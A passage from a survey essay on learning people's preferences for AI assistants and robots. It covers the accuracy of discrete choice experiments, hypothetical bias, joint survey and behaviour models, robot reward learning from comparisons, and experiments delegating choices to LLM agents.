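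*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) updated the review with newer studies. Average sensitivity was 89% and average specificity was 52% (confidence interval 32% to 72%). The studies differ so much that these averages are a poor guide to any one of them. The table gives results for six of them, using Zhang and colleagues' counts. The "constant guess" column shows how often predicting the more common answer for everybody would be right.

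| Health choice | People | Accepted | Survey correct | Constant guess | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu vaccination | 418 | 63% | 94% | 63% | 94% | 94% |
| Preventive tuberculosis treatment | 204 | 75% | 83% | 75% | 97% | 43% |
| Hepatitis B vaccination of newborns | 247 | 84% | 80% | 84% | 92% | 15% |
| Colorectal cancer screening | 568 | 92% | 90% | 92% | 98% | 6% |
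| Pharmacy health check | 133 | 29% | 43% | 71% | 92% | 22% |
| Pharmacist's talk about alcohol | 162 | 27% | 55% | 73% | 28% | 65% |

For six of the review's twelve outcomes, the survey did better than always guessing the more common answer. That comparison is harsh for a health service planning something new, which doesn't know in advance which answer will be more common, but fair for an assistant that has worked for its owner for a year.

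Much of the improvement in specificity came from one Dutch team. Without its three studies, pooled specificity falls to 39%. The team's models let people differ in how consistently they choose, and most also let people differ in their general inclination to refuse. In two of its colorectal screening studies, specificity was 76% in the one that included this second feature and 6% in the one that didn't. This is weak evidence, because the samples were different and only 33 people refused in the first study and 48 in the second. Still, it would take little effort for an assistant to estimate how readily its owner turns down proposals in general, separately from the owner's views on specific features such as layovers.

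Some of the improvement may come from the two reviews counting the same results differently. For one study of a breathing device for sleep apnoea, Quaife and colleagues recorded 3 refusals, while Zhang and colleagues recorded 81. Both reviews may also overstate the surveys' accuracy, because some studies traced only about a quarter of the people surveyed, and those who accepted may have been easier to trace.

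The reviews mostly concern whether people accept one thing, but an assistant often has to choose between several. Zhang and colleagues describe one study of how patients choose between hospitals. A survey of Dutch patients predicted that 59% of those with breast cancer would choose a hospital known for high-quality care, but 22% did, and most went to hospitals nearby. For cataract surgery, the survey predicted 54% and the actual figure was 34%. An assistant that relied on such answers would overestimate how often its owner would choose a high-quality hospital over a closer one.

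Other people can also affect the decision. Zhang and colleagues mention a planned study of prostate cancer treatment that researchers abandoned during testing because patients' choices depended so much on their doctors and partners. A survey of one owner's preferences would also miss the influence of other people.

### Swiss citizenship votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, and voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) recreated these decisions in a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities, more than ten years after the last votes.

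The best design showed two applicants side by side in a table and asked respondents to accept or reject each one. On average, its estimates of how much each characteristic mattered were within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes, and the largest error was 9 points. It also reproduced the main finding from the referendums, that applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. This accuracy is impressive because respondents had good reason to hide their prejudices.

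The survey may still have been wrong about individual voters, because errors about individuals can cancel out in average effects, as they do in market shares. Hainmueller and colleagues could not check for such errors because the ballots were secret, so respondents' answers could not be matched to their votes.

The survey also overestimated overall support, predicting that 21% of the real applicants would be rejected when 37% were. So respondents compared applicants much as voters had, but were too generous to all of them. An assistant that made this kind of error would rank its owner's options well but act too often, because it would overestimate how much the owner approved of each one.

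The survey design that described one applicant at a time in a short paragraph looked most like the real leaflets, but it performed badly. With that design, 72% of respondents accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% when they saw two side by side in a table. An owner who gets proposals one at a time may likewise approve them all without much thought. One version of the survey also predicted the actual votes poorly when Hainmueller and colleagues gave it to students and staff at a university in Zurich. The correlation was only 0.13, compared with 0.34 in the main sample. A hierarchical Bayes model that starts from the wrong population has the same problem.

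### How the bias varies between fields

Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Health studies often found negligible bias, studies of consumer goods and transport usually found significant bias, and environmental studies had mixed results. In one pair of experiments, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for an ordinary voucher, perhaps because a hypothetical donation lets people feel generous without spending anything. An owner may similarly overstate to an assistant how much extra they would pay for a lower-carbon flight.

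These fields, however, compared stated choices with different kinds of behaviour. In the second part of the review, Haghani and colleagues sort the comparisons by realism. In 39 comparisons, mostly from psychology, environmental economics and consumer research, the "real" choices were survey or laboratory choices with some consequences. Health researchers more often used choices made in the field. Only seven comparisons used behaviour that researchers had observed without influencing it. Health surveys may therefore look better or worse than consumer surveys partly because of what researchers compared them with.

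The Swiss results match a pattern found in several fields. Many studies found bias in how often people said they would buy or take part, and in the total they said they would pay, but not in how they traded one attribute against another.

Trade-offs involving time may be an exception. Haghani and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Krčál and colleagues, which says most studies find that people value saving travel time substantially less in surveys than on real journeys. If that applies to layovers, an assistant that divides its owner's stated $60 an hour by the average overstatement for consumer goods will adjust it in the wrong direction.

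### When extra questions make predictions worse

Shrinkage assumes that an owner's twentieth answer comes from the same part-worths as the first. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, give evidence that it may not. They reanalysed an experiment in which 70 people made 20 choices between Dell computers while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person also made a separate test choice from six computers. This choice was much more likely than the others to determine what the winner of a prize draw received.

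Li and colleagues estimated each person's part-worths from the first two survey questions, then the first three, and so on. They scored each set of estimates by the average probability it gave to the computer the person picked in the test. When the test came after the survey, this score peaked at 69% with six questions and fell as later answers were added. When the test came first, it peaked at 56% with only three questions.

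The eye-tracking data suggest a reason. People looked at 77% of the available information on the first question and 61% on the last, and they increasingly compared the computers on just a few attributes. This is a sensible way to get through a repetitive task, because respondents learn where each number is on the screen and which differences decide most of their choices, and they stop reading the rest. But someone buying one computer hasn't had 19 rounds in which to learn to ignore attributes such as screen size.

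The shortcuts also depend on how the options are presented. In another experiment, 300 people chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. When the same delays were shown in hours instead of days, people compared the delays more and were less willing to wait. Both experiments gave some participants what they had chosen, but this incentive didn't prevent the problem.

The evidence is weaker for behaviour outside a survey. Li and colleagues also used 20 adaptive questions about money and time to predict a second set of survey choices, self-reported habits such as smoking and flossing, and the credit scores of 417 people. Accuracy for the survey choices peaked after seven to nine questions and then fell. For the habits and credit scores, it levelled off after six or seven questions without a statistically clear fall. The later adaptive questions were also harder, which may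 have added errors. Questions beyond the first six or so seem to have added little and sometimes reduced accuracy.

An assistant can avoid most of this by asking a few questions per trip and varying their form. Adaptation may also sometimes help, a possibility Li and colleagues leave open. Someone who buys the same groceries every week has probably developed shortcuts in the shop too, so their later answers might predict those purchases better.

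### Estimating from stated and observed choices together

Li and colleagues also recommend combining survey answers with real choices. The standard way to do this is to fit one model to both, with the same part-worths but a different noise level for each source. Bookings follow the usual logit formula, with V for the utility explained by an option's attributes. Survey answers follow the same formula with an added scale, θ:

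P(says A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(V(A) − V(B))))

The scale θ is the noise level of the bookings divided by that of the survey answers. It is usually above 1, because a survey describes each option completely, while a real choice depends on many things the analyst doesn't see. The analyst finds the part-worths and θ that make the stated and observed choices together as probable as possible. Haghani and colleagues report that in some of the earliest comparisons, made in environmental economics in the 1990s, surveys and behaviour led to similar conclusions once analysts allowed for this difference in scale.

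Suppose an owner has answered a survey and made many bookings, but has never been offered an early flight. The survey answers and the bookings, fitted separately, give these weights:

| Weight | Survey | Bookings | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of price | −1.66 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| One hour of layover | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Departure before 7 a.m. | −1.6 | unknown | −0.8 |

The layover weight is twice as large in the survey as in the bookings, so the joint model sets θ to 2 and halves the survey's weight for early departures. It takes the price weight from the bookings, because people spend more freely when the money is hypothetical. These two weights, one from each source, put the value of avoiding an early departure at $80, compared with $96 from the survey alone.

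But the result depends on the analyst's assumption that, apart from scale, the layover weight was the same in both sources and the price weight was not. The analyst can't test that assumption with these data. If the reverse is true, θ is 1.66 and avoiding an early start is worth $96 to the owner after all. With more attributes in both sources, the analyst can check whether a single θ fits most of them. The weight for early departures still comes entirely from the survey, so if the owner had stopped reading departure times by the tenth question, that error carries over to the joint estimate.

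The same model can use an owner's responses to an assistant's proposals. Accepting a proposal is a choice between the proposed action and whatever would happen otherwise:

P(accepts) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + V(action) − V(alternative))))

The constant a measures how readily this owner accepts proposals in general. The survey should have its own constant, since the Swiss and health studies suggest that people accept proposals more readily in surveys than in practice. Rejections are especially valuable because surveys predict them badly. The assistant should ask for a reason where it can. For example, an owner who rejects a flight because the meeting has moved has revealed nothing about layovers. Silence is weaker evidence than approval, because an owner who never looks at the proposals appears to accept all of them.

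### When the assistant chose what to show

Observed choices can also mislead, because people in different circumstances may have different preferences. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, give the example of retirement. People in poor health work less, but they may also differ from healthy people in how much they value leisure or worry about risk. Comparing the two groups therefore doesn't show how poor health would change a given person's decision.

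Their method uses stated preferences to correct for this, and it doesn't require the part-worths to match. Researchers first ask people how likely they are to be working in two years if their health is good, and if it is poor. They then group people who gave the same answers and, within each group, compare the actual decisions of people whose health turned out good with those of people whose health turned out poor. Finally, they average the results across groups, weighting each group by its share of the population. The method works however much people exaggerate, provided that people with different relevant traits give different answers. If the survey answers and the behaviour data come from different people, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate.

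In data from a large US survey of older people, stated answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from actual choices were smaller, and estimates that combined both kinds of data were close to those from actual choices. In this case, hypothetical bias seems to have mattered more than hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people.

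For an assistant, the hidden differences could matter much more, because the assistant chooses which owners see each option. Suppose half of all owners tolerate early flights and accept 70% of them, while the other half accept 10%. The assistant can mostly tell the two groups apart, and shows a given early flight to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. In its logs, owners accept 64% of the early flights they are shown. If it showed them to everyone, the figure would be 40%. Grouping owners by what they said about early flights beforehand, as in Méango and colleagues' method, would recover the 40%.

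An assistant with a single owner has to compare that owner's trips. If it proposes early flights only when the owner's calendar is empty the evening before, the owner will accept most of them, and the assistant may conclude that they don't mind getting up early. Asking before each trip how the owner would feel about an early start would let the assistant compare trips that got similar answers, although one person might take years to make enough trips. The method also needs some early flights in every group of trips, including those where the owner said "probably not".

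The assistant must also record every option it showed the owner. If every flight it showed had a layover of four hours or more, choosing a four-hour layover is no sign that the owner likes long layovers. An analyst who sees only the booking and compares it with all the flights on sale that day would wrongly conclude that the owner likes them.

The developers of an assistant have an advantage over economists studying retirement because they control the rule that decides what people see. They can have the assistant add an option it would normally leave out on a small, random share of trips. This imposes less on the owner than booking a random flight, because the owner can ignore the extra option. If the assistant also records the probability of showing each option, analysts can weight each response by one over that probability. In the example above, responses from owners who dislike early flights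 would count nine times as much as the others, and the estimate would again be 40%, though it would be noisy because so few of those owners saw the flight.

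## User studies of robots that learn from comparisons

Unlike a flight, which has a published price and departure time, a robot's movement has no ready-made list of features. Somebody has to choose the features, or a program has to learn them, before an owner's comparisons can show how much each one matters.

### Turning a movement into features

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. They record each movement at 21 points, and the arm has seven joints, so the joint angles alone amount to 147 numbers. Nobody could say how much they value each number, so the researchers use features a person would recognise: the arm's distance from a laptop and from a person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. They add up each feature along the path and score the movement by a weighted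 sum of the totals. The rest of the mathematics is the same as in a conjoint model.

Features chosen by hand can leave out something the owner cares about, just as a flight survey can leave out refundability. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that instead learn features from many recorded movements by compressing each movement into a few numbers, so nobody has to name the features. But this kind of compression tends to keep whatever varies most between movements, which may not be what people care about. For example, moving a knife a few centimetres closer to someone's arm may matter to that person but hardly changes the robot's joint angles.

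Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by fixing the robot's task and letting users adjust three settings: its speed, how often it announces what it is doing, and how far away it stays. These settings are attributes with levels, as in a consumer survey. The drawback is that users can express preferences only about the settings the designers chose.

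### Teaching a robot with a few comparisons

Early research on volume removal and information gain relied heavily on simulated users. Several 2026 trials instead tested how much a robot can learn from the few questions real people will answer.

In *CRED* (2026), participants answered six comparisons for a tabletop task and six for a navigation task. The study tested three ways of generating the comparisons. The new method, which designs the robot's surroundings as well as choosing its movements, recovered the intended reward more consistently than the other two. Physical robots then acted on the learned rewards.

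Merker and colleagues assume that the owner has already demonstrated the task. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to other people, and the robot may then draw the wrong conclusion about that distance. Their method corrects the robot's starting estimate in three ways:

- It keeps what the robot inferred about features that the demonstrations controlled well, such as the distance to the laptop.
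- It discards what the robot inferred about features that the demonstrations controlled poorly, such as the distance to people.
- It sets the weights of features that a language model considers irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, close to zero.

Choosing questions by information gain then favours comparisons whose options differ in the neglected features, and the robot tells the user to focus on those features. In simulation, the corrected estimate did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when there were few questions. In a user study with ten comparisons for each of two tasks, the correction and the explanations each made the learned reward significantly more accurate, and using both worked better than using either alone.

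A conjoint analyst might object to telling people to ignore the other features. If the owner judges two movements only by their distance from people, the answer can show that the owner wants more distance, but not how much closer to the laptop they would let the cup pass in exchange. In this model, the estimated trade-off depends on how consistently the owner answers relative to the consistency the designer assumed. A few questions that set people's safety against the laptop's would measure the trade-off directly.

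Dennler and colleagues describe how users see no progress while teaching a robot that chooses options by information gain, even though its estimate of their preferences keeps improving. The most informative options are ones that the robot currently scores equally but that look very different to the user. Once the estimate is nearly right, options with equal scores are also about equally good for the user, and in this model the most different ones are all mediocre, so the movements the robot shows don't improve.

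One method samples many movements around the ones the user has ranked highly, groups them into clusters and shows the centre of each cluster, so that the options are both fairly good and easy to tell apart. Users ranked three behaviours at a time to teach a real robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot, Blossom, to make expressive gestures. They preferred this method to choosing options by information gain alone and to a search that sampled near their favourites without spreading the options out.

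Shankar and colleagues tested how tiring comparisons are for people with severe physical impairments. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot fetching objects in a kitchen and gave their preferences in three ways:

| Method | Average time | What participants completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about each setting | 4 min 10 s | All of it |
| Comparisons of every pair of configurations | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 comparisons |
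| Feedback in their own words | 6 min 16 s | All of it, in 4 to 226 words |

Participants reported much less effort and frustration with open-ended feedback than with comparisons. A language model turned their comments into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side. Participants and three occupational therapists rated the rules highly.

The comparison method was unusually demanding, however. Participants had to compare every pair because their preference for one feature may depend on another. For example, a user might like a fast robot and a silent robot but be startled by one that is both. A conjoint analyst would need far fewer questions to estimate a few part-worths and perhaps one or two interactions. At the participants' pace of about 44 seconds per comparison, six questions would have taken under four and a half minutes and ten just over seven. The study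 shows that exhaustive comparison is impractical for these users, but a short adaptive survey might have been no more tiring than talking. The study also doesn't show which method produces the best robot behaviour, because fatigue left the comparison data incomplete and Shankar and colleagues didn't test the resulting behaviours against each other.

### Users who feel the result and users who watch

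An exoskeleton wearer feels each gait before judging it. In 2020 Maegan Tucker, Ellen Novoseller and colleagues had people walk in a lower-body exoskeleton, compare the gaits they had just tried and suggest improvements. Their program used the answers to choose the next gaits. Most users who teach robots by comparison have less direct experience of what they are judging, and in some trials the preferences aren't even their own:

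| Trial | Questions | What users experienced | Whose preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CRED* | 6 comparisons per task | Pairs of robot movements | Set by the instructions |
| Merker and colleagues | 10 comparisons per task | A simulated robot | Set by the researchers |
| Shankar and colleagues | About 41 comparisons | Videos of a real robot | The user's own |
| Dennler and colleagues | Rankings of 3 behaviours | Real handovers and gestures | The user's own |

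In the navigation task of *CRED*, for example, the instructions said that the robot could cross grass but that such routes might use more energy. Setting the goal for participants gives researchers a correct answer to compare with the learned reward. But the trial then measures how well a method recovers an instruction, so it can't show whether people misjudge what they would want.

Users who judge a robot from a video could show something like hypothetical bias. Someone watching a clip may prefer a fast robot because waiting is boring, then want a slower one when it carries a knife past them. Shankar and colleagues cite research which found that, for simple tasks, people give similar feedback on videos and on robots they meet in person. Their participants also knew what it is like to have things fetched for them, since people with these impairments often rely on caregivers for this. But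 the study left out feeding and physical handovers, for which video is probably a worse substitute.

None of these trials measured hypothetical bias, which can remain even when people see a robot in person if they don't have to live with their answers. To measure it, researchers could show two groups the same movements and tell only one group that its answers will determine how the robot works beside them for the next hour. Both groups would then make a final choice that the robot carries out. The average overstatement of 21% from consumer research couldn't be used to predict the result, since that figure concerns money and people who compare robot movements usually aren't paying for them.

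Dennler and colleagues' method gives users some incentive to answer carefully even without such a promise. Each ranking moves the next set of behaviours closer to the ones the user liked, so a careless answer leads to worse handovers a minute later. Choosing questions only for information gain doesn't reward careful answers in this way, because an accurate answer may not make the next question any more pleasant.

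### What people judge when they compare movements

Most reward-learning methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. This is reasonable for a flight, which the owner judges as a whole, but a clip often shows only part of a task. Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its destination and each move has a reward of −1. In one clip, it makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 choice, although nearly everyone would prefer the first.

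Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward still obtainable from that point. Leaving out the bonus for arriving, which is the same for both clips, V(start) is −6. The van that moves closer has four moves left, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0. The van that moves away has eight left, so its regret is −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. Putting the difference into the logit formula gives a 98% chance that people prefer the van that moves closer.

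Knox and colleagues tested this with 50 people, who learned the rewards in a simple simulated delivery game and then made 1,812 comparisons. The average prediction penalty (the negative logarithm described earlier) was 0.62 for the total reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically gave people's answers a probability of about 54% and 57%. The regret model did better, but neither predicted individual answers well, partly because people could also answer "same", which neither model allows for. Robot behaviour learned with the regret model also tended to score higher on the game's real rewards.

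The total-reward model has a further problem that doesn't arise with products. Adding a constant to every flight's utility doesn't change which flight is best, but adding a constant to a robot's reward for every step can change what the robot does. A robot that loses one point per step should finish quickly, while one that earns one point per step may do better by never finishing. Under the total-reward model, comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish these two rewards, because the constant adds the same amount to both clips.

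In some tasks, a designer can avoid the disagreement between the models by showing whole behaviours. The two models make identical predictions if both clips start in the same place, run until the task ends and involve no chance events. Comparing whole behaviours is also more like choosing between flights, but watching a robot clean an entire kitchen twice would take a long time.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the opposite approach and changed how people answer so that it fits the model. They again taught participants the game's rewards, then varied what they showed, taught or asked them:

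- **Displaying the numbers.** Showing each clip's total reward or regret moved answers towards whichever measure appeared on the screen. Each group had about 40 people. A real robot couldn't do this, because it would already need to know the owner's reward.
- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the measures, and their answers moved strongly towards it. When other participants had to apply their training in a new game, it still worked for total reward but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them.
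- **Rewording the question.** With nine people per group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which one they preferred moved answers slightly towards total reward. Asking which showed "better decision-making" had no statistically clear effect.

Answers that fit the model better didn't always produce a better reward. After people learned to judge by total reward, the program learned worse rewards from their answers than from the untrained group's. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to favour one model significantly shifted answers towards a different one.

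These results suggest that a preference model should account for how a comparison is worded. "Which would you rather have the robot do?" and "Which did the robot do better?" can have different answers if a robot takes a foolish risk and gets lucky. An assistant should therefore use one wording consistently or record which wording it used. Because participants used rewards they had been taught, the experiments can't show whether training would also change what owners think they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave tests with robots to future work.

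### Preferences described in words

Some values are difficult to turn into a fixed list of features. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) asked 21 people to judge when a simulated agent was behaving respectfully. The agent collected apples and rubbish on a grid where it and three other agents each owned an orchard. Participants explained their judgments using 12 features, including whether the agent stayed in its own orchard and whether it entered only the orchards of agents that had already entered its own. Only two participants used the same set of features.

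Blair and colleagues' system shows a participant a few varied clips and asks whether the agent acted respectfully and why. GPT-4 Turbo then guesses which features the person is using and suggests others to consider. After the person responds, the system asks about a clip it is unsure of, and a language model then uses the whole conversation to judge new clips. In a second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve in accidents where either choice would kill someone.

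| Method | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with guided reflection | 68% | 65% |
| The same clips and explanations, without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate model for each person, 30 examples | 59% | 67% or 79% |
| One model for everyone, 30 examples from each person | 48% | 77% |

The scores for respect average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50%. A conversation with four examples and some reflection predicted respect better than an individual model trained on 30 examples. A model trained on all 630 pooled examples was useless because people disagreed too much about respect. They agreed more about the driving dilemmas, where the pooled model clearly beat the conversation.

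In the driving study, pooling also beat individual models when the input was pictures, but not when it was a list of facts about each scenario. The pooled model, which had everyone's answers, scored 77% with either input, while models with only one person's answers scored 67% with pictures and 79% with the list.

The gain from reflection is harder to interpret, because participants labelled the test cases after the conversation. Many participants in the first study said their idea of respect had changed during the conversation, sometimes because of the system's suggestions. The version without reflection had to predict these later judgments from earlier explanations. Some of the gain may therefore come from people changing their minds rather than from the system learning their views more accurately. Collecting labels both before and after the conversation would separate these two effects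 and show whether the system was steering people towards features it could recognise.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) also represents preferences in words, for a robot that puts away groceries. The robot sees two demonstrations of someone arranging a fridge. A language model then writes five rules that would explain them, such as keeping fruit on the top shelf, and plans an arrangement for each rule. The system asks yes-or-no questions chosen by information gain. It stops when one plan is nearly as good as the best plan for each rule that is still plausible, so it doesn't ask about differences that wouldn't affect where the groceries go.

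APRICOT inferred the correct preference in 58% of 100 test cases, with an average of 2.15 questions. Two versions that let a language model run the questioning without the Bayesian calculation were correct in 39% and 43% of cases and asked more questions. Summarising the demonstrations without asking any questions gave 35%. A language model played the user in these tests, so they don't show whether real people could answer the questions consistently. Wang, Chin and colleagues also ran the planner on a real robot in nine fridge scenarios. In the hardest ones, it found a workable place for 96% of the items and followed the inferred preference, which could itself be wrong, for 89%.

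The method assumes that one of its five rules matches what the owner wants. If none does, asking yes-or-no questions can only identify the least bad one.

### Sharing rewards between similar users

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a compromise between one reward model for everybody and one for each person, partly for regulatory reasons. In the United States, powered exoskeletons for medical use need software validation and clinical evaluation, which a manufacturer can do more easily for five ways of walking than for thousands.

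Kim and colleagues' program first learns features from everyone's recorded movements, ignoring the labels. It then assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts that user's "good" and "bad" labels, and refits each model mainly to its own group. After repeating these two steps, it trains one robot policy per group. In simulations of walking and running robots, with 30 users who each labelled 50 or 100 clips, three or five groups gave higher average satisfaction than a single policy or fully individual ones. The worst-off 30% of users also did better. The advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels to imitate human mistakes.

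Each user was a script that weighted three features of a movement, so the results don't show whether real people's preferences form a few groups. Blair and colleagues' participants hardly ever relied on the same set of features, which is a reason to doubt that they do, at least for values as vague as respect. Grouping is also less flexible than hierarchical Bayes, because further answers from an unusual owner can do little more than move them to another group. For example, if none of the five ways of walking suits a wearer, answering more questions won't add one that does.

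## Experiments on delegating choices to AI agents

An owner can tell an assistant what they want in writing, or let it infer this from their past choices. Both methods can fail. For example, an agent told to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may pick one with a very long layover because the traveller never thought to rule that out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives this example, then compares the two methods in an experiment with real money.

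### Written instructions and past choices

In the experiment, 267 US adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. While they could still look at those choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them. They then chose from 13 new pairs, not knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these choices to score the agents. One agent was given only the person's first 13 choices, and the other was given only the instructions. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

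Everyone received $5 plus the outcome of one lottery. A random draw decided whether that lottery was chosen by the person, the agent given their choices, the agent given their instructions, or whichever of the two agents the person had picked to act for them. The first 13 choices therefore affected people's pay only through an agent's predictions, much as in the RankOrder mechanism.

| What the prediction used | New choices predicted correctly |
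|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A risk-preference model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The agent given a person's choices got about one more prediction in thirty right than the agent given the person's instructions. Two of the 13 choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the harder questions or from the ones designed to expose inconsistent attitudes to risk. Easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better, revealed less because nearly everyone answers them the same way. Most of both agents' accuracy came from a general idea of what people like, since an agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time.

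The last row shows a standard economic model that uses a single number for how much a person dislikes risk, adds logit errors, and fits that number to the 13 choices. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent given the same choices, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore seems to have used the choices about as well as a simple fitted model. The older language models in Qiu and colleagues' flight game barely learned from a user's choices, although that game involved four attributes and not just an attitude to risk.

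Ellis and Huang attribute the weaker result for instructions mainly to people's difficulty in putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence, in the fourth row of the table, is that an agent given instructions Claude wrote from a person's choices did about as well as one that saw the choices themselves. This suggests that written instructions can convey what the choices reveal, even though people's own instructions did not. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as people's and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. Some participants may have been able to describe their preferences but not bothered, since the experiment required them to spend only a minute on the task.

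An assistant could use this result by drafting a description of its owner from past bookings and letting the owner correct it, though the quality of the draft would matter. Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI. Most results were similar, but instructions written by GPT-5.4 were no better than people's own, at 71%. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when given Claude's instructions instead.

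An assistant that has both its owner's instructions and past choices must decide which to follow when they conflict. Two Claude agents, one given the instructions and the other the choices, made different predictions about a quarter of the time. Each question had only two options, so one agent was always right when they disagreed, and the averages imply that it was the agent with the choices in about 57% of these cases. Yet when Claude received both kinds of information, it sided with the instructions in 67% of them. GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicts. Deferring to an owner's explicit instructions may be good policy for other reasons, but here it meant that Claude favored the slightly less accurate source.

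Giving an agent a person's choices instead of their instructions helped most when the person broke the rules of expected utility theory. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter, so under the theory the person should prefer the same prize in both. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the instructions and by 2.6 for the agent with the choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well. A person with reversals would have to explain in their instructions how they treat probabilities as well as how they value money.

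The agent based on people's choices predicted better for 46% of people and the agent based on their instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of people had picked the better agent to act for them, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. People mostly picked the agent they believed was better, but those beliefs were often wrong.

This failure may look worse than it was. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 test questions per person, so luck on those questions often decided which agent counted as better. Someone who knew which agent would serve them better over hundreds of choices could easily have appeared wrong. Still, the result shows that an owner's judgment is a poor way to choose between agents after so little experience.

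The test also favored the agent that learned from choices. Many of the new questions were slight variations on the old ones, so this agent had often seen the person answer something very similar. The screen also showed everything relevant about each lottery, since a lottery has no attributes beyond its prizes and their probabilities. With flights, a parent can write that they must take a child to school at 8:30, and this one sentence may be more useful to an agent than dozens of choices between layovers. The parent would find it much harder to write down how much they would pay to avoid an hour of layover. Ellis and Huang's result probably applies better to trade-offs like this one than to rules or to attributes that the choices don't show.

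### Why some people's agents do better

If two owners' agents get different results, the owners may have wanted different things or one may have given better instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra ruled out the first explanation by giving all participants the same goal. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's agent, and these agents negotiated over a used Toyota Camry with other participants' agents. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal therefore gave the two sides $4,000 to divide, and participants earned a larger bonus if their agents captured more of it. They could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their instructions.

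The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to this information. A numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63%. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to this pattern. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". In this task, however, good instructions also required a good bargaining strategy, and someone who bargains badly might still describe their taste in flights well.

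An assistant can also interview its owner, who then doesn't have to write anything. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude asked 69 of the company's employees what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their answers went into the instructions for each person's agent. Each employee had a $100 budget, and they exchanged the real goods their agents had agreed on. Practical Ecommerce's *A Preview of Agentic Marketplaces* reports that the experiment's two models performed differently and that people did not notice when they got a poorer result. Satisfaction surveys would miss such losses, which is a reason to test the agents directly.

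### Estimating an agent's own part-worths

*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) treats an agent's choices as an imperfect reflection of its user's preferences. Some of the mismatch comes from tendencies the agent has regardless of the user, which researchers can measure by running a choice experiment with the agent as the respondent. The resulting part-worths summarise how the agent chooses, whether or not it has desires of its own.

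In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied an agent's purchases in a mock online shop. They asked the agent to buy something that would suit a typical person and showed it a page with eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, such as toothpaste or washing machines. On every page they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted a logit model to the agent's purchases.

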